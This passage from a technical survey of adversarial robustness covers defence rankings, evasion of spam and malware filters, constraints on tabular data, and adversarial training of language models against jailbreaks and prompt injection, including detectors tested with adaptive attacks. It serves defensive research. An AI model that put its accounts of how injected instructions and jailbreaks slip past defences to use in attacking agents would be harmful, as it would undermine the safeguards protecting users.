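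The rankings of defences changed considerably with the radius. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places across the radii tested. To rank defences without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best defence, whose distance on each image is the largest that any network in the pool achieves. They call this ratio the Defense Optimality Index. The table shows the index as a percentage, alongside robust accuracy at the standard radius, for four CIFAR-10 networks.

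| Network and training norm | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ∞ index | ℓ2 accuracy | ℓ2 index | ℓ1 accuracy | ℓ1 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6, ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 87.7 | 62.7% | 54.2 | 7.8% | 25.5 |
| C19, ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 83.7 | 70.3% | 59.5 | 10.4% | 28.0 |
| C8, ℓ1 | 35.7% | 43.3 | 62.2% | 73.9 | 51.7% | 81.9 |
| C9, all three | 36.0% | 45.6 | 58.9% | 60.4 | 40.3% | 60.0 |

In ℓ2, C19 leads C8 by eight points at the standard radius of 0.5, but C8 has a much higher index because it withstands large perturbations better.

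The index still involves a choice of radius, because it gives equal weight to all radii up to the largest distance in the pool, including radii at which the true label may have changed. It ranks networks exactly as their average distance does, since the area under a curve equals the average distance and the imaginary defence is the same for every network in the pool. It can also hide weak inputs. For the earlier classifiers A (four distances of 0.5) and B (two of 0.1 and two of 1.5), the imaginary defence has distances of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1. A scores 50 and B scores 80, although half of B's inputs fail at 0.1. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where along the curve a defence is strong, and they advise choosing between defences by the part of the curve that matters for the application.

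They also suggest a way to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve. This result holds for their ensemble, but a stronger attack could also lower the established defence's curve.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the ensembles can overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients, as PGD did for the MNIST network with threshold filters. Scionis and colleagues say that testers can add gradient-free attacks to the pool. Until someone does, AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack is a useful extra check.

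## Studies of spam, malware and language models

An attacker who alters a photograph has to keep it looking the same, and a norm ball roughly describes that limit. Other attacks have different limits. An altered spam email still has to convey its offer, altered malware still has to run, and a text meant to mislead a language model still has to convey its instruction. A defender can formulate both the worst-case loss and the minimal perturbation distance for these attacks, but the allowed changes may go in only one direction, form a set with gaps, or include texts that are not close to the original under any norm.

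### Spam filters and PDF malware

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested whether the dual-norm theorem for linear classifiers predicts which spam and malware filters are hardest to evade. Their attacker knew the classifier completely and altered only malicious samples. The spam filter had one yes-or-no feature for each of 200 informative words. The PDF malware filter had 114 features, which counted keywords for actions such as opening an embedded document. In each of five repetitions, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples and trained on half of them.

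Spammers want to change as few words as possible. With yes-or-no features, the number of changed words equals the ℓ1 norm of the change, so by the theorem, the penalty to use is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. Demontis and colleagues compared five penalties in support vector machines with the hinge loss.

| Regulariser | Penalty | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (standard) | ½‖w‖₂² | few exact zeros |
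| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖∞ | many of equal size, few zeros |
| ℓ1 | ‖w‖₁ | many zeros |
| Elastic net | (1 − λ)‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂² | adjustable number of zeros |
| Octagonal | (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞ | zeros, with a limit on the largest |

The classifier with the ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks as the attacker changed more features, which is what the theorem predicts. Demontis and colleagues also tried ℓ2 attacks on handwritten digits. There, the standard and elastic-net classifiers resisted ℓ2 attacks better, while the ℓ∞ and octagonal classifiers resisted ℓ1 attacks better.

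The octagonal penalty is a compromise between security and sparse weights. Zero weights save computation, which matters on phones and embedded devices, but the ℓ∞ penalty produces few of them. With ρ = 0.5, the octagonal penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 and 0.75 for two weights of 0.5, so it discourages reliance on one feature. Its ℓ1 part still pushes the weights of uninformative features to zero. In the experiments, the octagonal classifier was reasonably secure and had far more zero weights than the ℓ∞ one.

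These results support the theorem, although the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalties, because Demontis and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by a score that rewarded evenly spread weights and zero weights as well as accuracy. The theorem also describes the attacker only approximately, because a spammer can add or remove each word only once. If an email contains three words with weights 3, 1 and 1, removing two of them lowers its spam score by at most 4. The dual-norm formula gives 6 because it lets the attacker apply both changes to the word with weight 3.

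PDF files restrict the attacker further. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the perturbation set contains only nonnegative changes. If a high score means "malicious", the attacker can lower it only by adding keywords with negative weights. An ℓ1 budget of r can then lower the score by at most r times the size of the most negative weight, which can be much less than r‖w‖∞.

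For example, with weights (4, −1) and a score of 2, an attacker who can raise or lower either feature needs a change of 0.5 to reach the boundary, while one who can only add keywords needs a change of 2. If no weight is negative, adding keywords never lowers the score, so the minimal distance is infinite, but such a classifier cannot use any keyword as evidence that a file is harmless.

Demontis and colleagues also used the evenness of a classifier's weights as a measure of security, calculated as ‖w‖₁/(n‖w‖∞), where n is the number of features. On the PDF data, the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the standard one but was more secure. They explain that the measure allows for changes in both directions, whereas their attack only increased the counts.

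### Rules that valid inputs must obey

In many kinds of data, the features also depend on each other. For example, only network connections that use TCP can have TCP flags, so a record that combines these flags with another protocol is impossible, however close it is to a real one. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) therefore keep only the part of the norm ball that satisfies the rules of the domain. They also keep each feature within the range seen for its original class, so that an altered network attack is likely to remain an attack.

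Their algorithm learns the rules from real records. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that a record violates. If there are two yes-or-no features and the only records are (no, no) and (yes, yes), the remaining rules require the features to be equal. The algorithm found 5,330 rules in a network-intrusion dataset and 1,995 in a phishing dataset.

Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke these rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a solver to repair the examples by changing up to a fifth of the features, and counted those it could not repair as correctly classified. In the phishing experiment, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

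Part of that apparent robustness came from PGD being a poor attack for such data, because it changes many features at once and so tends to break many rules. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes one feature per step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. They argue that ℓ0 is the most suitable measure here, because a change in packet rate and a change of protocol have no common unit.

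The rules also make the inner problem harder. When Sheatsley and colleagues enforced them at every step, the valid region around some inputs split into small, disconnected parts, and the attack could not move between them.

Restricting a ball to its valid part cannot lower the true robust accuracy. Yet *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that classify rows of tables, concludes that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness and leads to worse choices of model and defence. The direction of the error can depend on how the tester counts invalid examples. Suppose an attack that ignores the rules fools a model on 80 of 100 records, but 60 of the altered records are invalid. Robust accuracy is 20% if all 80 count as successful attacks and 80% if only the 20 valid ones do. If a perfect search among valid records would fool the model on 50, the true robust accuracy is 50%, so counting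 all 80 understates it and counting only the 20 overstates it.

Learned rules can be wrong as well. *CaFA* (2025), which proposes an attack based on database constraints, warns that altered records often satisfy rules learned in this way but are still impossible in practice. The rules can also be too strict: in tests by Sheatsley and colleagues, 1.7% of new network records and 0.45% of new phishing records broke rules learned from the training data, although all the records were real.

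In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images left about 800 records in each category of one feature, a pattern that indicates invalid data. A constrained version of the attack followed the data's rules and took little extra time. But a valid change can still be conspicuous, so testers usually need to measure its size too. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) keeps the ℓ2 norm because it is the most established choice, and notes that nobody had checked the proposed alternatives against human judgement.

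### Substitutes for a small ball in text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens are discrete, so text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The number of changed words is a poor measure of distance, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that attacks on language models usually have no distance limit. This leaves no natural radius for the worst-case objective and no agreed unit for the distance objective.

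The length of added text is one possible measure of perturbation size. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training against added text of one length protects against quadratically longer additions. It also notes that searching for harmful text during training often takes too much computation. Many defenders instead perturb the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and PGD can change these numbers by any amount.

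Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this method as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer r, the objective is

minimise over θ: c × E [ log p(h | e(x) + δ*) − log p(r | e(x) + δ*) ] + ordinary loss on harmless requests.

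Here e(x) is the list of embeddings, p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and c is a weight. The perturbation δ* makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.05. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the whole perturbation can therefore have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5.

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations, the values that the model's layers compute. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an ℓ2 radius of 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 at four depths. The larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger attacker, because the typical size of activations varies across models and layers.

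*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) sets the radius according to the scale of the features. Its detector protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or email. It removes suspicious sentences before the agent sees them. It represents each sentence with two blocks of 1,024 numbers. One block is the embedding of the sentence alone, and the other is the change in the embedding of the user's request and the whole document when the sentence is added.

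The training objective is

minimise over θ: (1 − a) × ordinary loss + a × E [ max of L(θ, x + δ, malicious) over allowed δ ],

where x is the description of a malicious sentence and a is the weight on the adversarial loss. No number in a block may change by more than 25% of the average absolute value in that block over the training data. If the average is 0.04, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.01. Doubling every feature would double the radius too, so the choice of units no longer matters. The 25% is still a convention, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbed description need not correspond to any possible text. To find δ, they take a single gradient step from a random start.

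### Whether the robustness carries over to real text

Fu and Wang tested six language models with six text-based jailbreak attacks, and the table shows success rates averaged over the attacks. "Regularised" is their own version of the method, which also penalises uneven singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions). Usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers over an older model's.

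| Model | Attack success: original | Embedding training | Regularised | Usefulness: original | Embedding training | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
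| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings clearly carried over to text, but every model became less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness. The regularised version preserved more of Vicuna's and Mistral's usefulness, but made Llama-3.1 less useful without making it more robust.

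Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical explanation, using a simplified linear model that learns regression tasks from examples in its input. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on those examples, and this bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. However, the inputs in this theory are continuous vectors that the attacker can change within an ℓ2 ball, so the result applies to discrete text only by analogy.

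Liu and colleagues tested their detector with an attacker that repeatedly rewrote its instructions in response to the defended agent's behaviour. They compared training on perturbed features with training on paraphrases that another language model had written in advance. The table shows, for two benchmarks, how many tasks a GPT-4o-mini agent completed without an attack and how often the adaptive attack succeeded.

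| Detector training | AgentDojo: tasks | Attack success | AgentDyn: tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Perturbed features, a = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Perturbed features, a = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, a = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Paraphrases, a = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

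Most of the protection came from the detector. Training on perturbed features reduced attack success further, so some robustness transferred here too, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. On AgentDyn with a = 0.05, it completed only 7% of its tasks, which makes its low attack success rate much less impressive. Paraphrases gave a similar trade-off and usually preserved slightly more usefulness.

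A detector can also lower attack success just by flagging more sentences. Lowering the ordinary detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced attack success on AgentDyn to 6.9%, the same as perturbed features with a = 0.01, but the agent then completed 18.3% of its tasks instead of 24.7%. On AgentDojo, the lower threshold hardly reduced attack success. Training on perturbed features therefore did more than make the detector stricter.

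Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained the language model itself to ignore injected instructions. They found that perturbing its input embeddings was faster than searching for text but not effective, so they searched for text instead. For each training example, one language model proposed eight injections, another scored how well they worked, and the process ran for 30 rounds.

Three adaptive attacks not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time on average against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with a new loss. They succeeded 89.6% of the time against an earlier defence trained on fixed injections. That defence had looked almost as secure as the new one under fixed attacks, which succeeded only 1.8% of the time. The new model averaged 47.5% on six ordinary benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model.

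The failure with embeddings shows that success in one feature space is weak evidence of success in another, even when both defences address prompt injection. It does not refute the results of Liu and colleagues, who perturbed a summary of a whole sentence in a small classifier. Searching for text was practical for a model of this size, since the full training run took 18 hours on 16 processors.

### The case for simpler objectives

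Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models has become too hard to measure. A tester has to decide what counts as harmful, collect requests, run an attack that may be weak, and have another model judge the answers, and a change in any of these steps can alter the result. For image classifiers, an attack with an unlimited radius should always succeed, so if it fails, the tester knows that something is wrong with the attack. For language models, even unlimited automatic attacks often fail where people succeed, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works.

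They propose that some studies work on smaller problems with clear answers. One study could test whether a model uses a slur, which is easier to detect than harm in general. Another could train a model to reveal a key only in response to a hidden input, so that researchers know a successful attack exists. They also call for open models, shared leaderboards and less emphasis on breaking the newest commercial systems.

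Even simple success criteria need checking. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. They checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one. Requiring agreement among nine verdicts from three judge models produced no errors. These results support the call for measurable objectives but not a general preference for text matching over judge models.

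Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests can create a false sense of security. Image defences that withstand norm-bounded attacks can fail against other changes, such as new colours or weather, and people have defeated language models with simple rewordings that automatic attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present their proposal as a complement to realistic testing. Embedding attacks suit this role because they are fast and have an exact radius, but a defender still has to test the finished model with text.

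### Modelling what the attacker wants

All these defences restrict what an attacker can change. A defender may also know which errors the attacker wants. A spammer gains when a filter accepts spam, but not when it rejects a legitimate email, so Demontis and colleagues altered only malicious samples. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, extend this idea to many classes. They describe an attacker by a utility u(y, y′), the benefit of having an input from class y labelled y′. The attacker picks the allowed perturbation δᵤ with the highest utility, and the defender solves

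minimise over θ: max over u in U of E [ L(θ, x + δᵤ, y) ],

where U is the set of utilities the defender considers plausible. If U contains every possible utility, the attacker may want any error, and with the 0–1 loss this is the ordinary worst-case objective. A smaller U lets the network ignore errors that nobody would pay for. The perturbation set S stays the same, so the defender still needs a norm and a radius. A distance version could similarly measure how far each input is from the nearest error that benefits the attacker.

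Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 using CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. One attacker wanted errors within a type, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and another wanted errors across types, such as a dog labelled as a truck.

| Training | Clean | Errors within a type | Errors across types | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
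| Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| For errors within a type | 78.9% | 52.5% | not reported | 40.7% |
| For errors across types | 85.1% | not reported | 73.4% | 33.4% |

When the attacker wants errors across types, a network designed for that goal is 6.0 points more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy is 5.3 points higher. If the attacker instead wants any error, it is 12.1 points less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network. To gain accuracy under attack by choosing the first network, a defender would have to be right about the attacker at least two thirds of the time.

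The risk is smaller on some data. On a set of road signs, a ResNet-18 trained for errors within a type had 61.7% accuracy even against an attacker who wanted any error, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training. A perfect solution of the worst-case objective would have been at least as accurate against this attacker, so adversarial training must have found a poor solution on this data.

To reduce the risk from a wrong guess about the attacker, Ehrenberg and colleagues sometimes replaced the expected attacker with a random one during training. They tested this on attackers who want one particular wrong label for each class. When the defender had guessed the labels correctly, the network outperformed adversarial training even with random attackers 80% of the time. When the guess was wrong and the real attacker was the most damaging alternative, the network did worse than adversarial training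 however often random attackers were used. A network trained against the weakest attacker did better when the real attacker was different but also wanted errors across types. It slightly outperformed adversarial training when trained with random attackers about 70% of the time.
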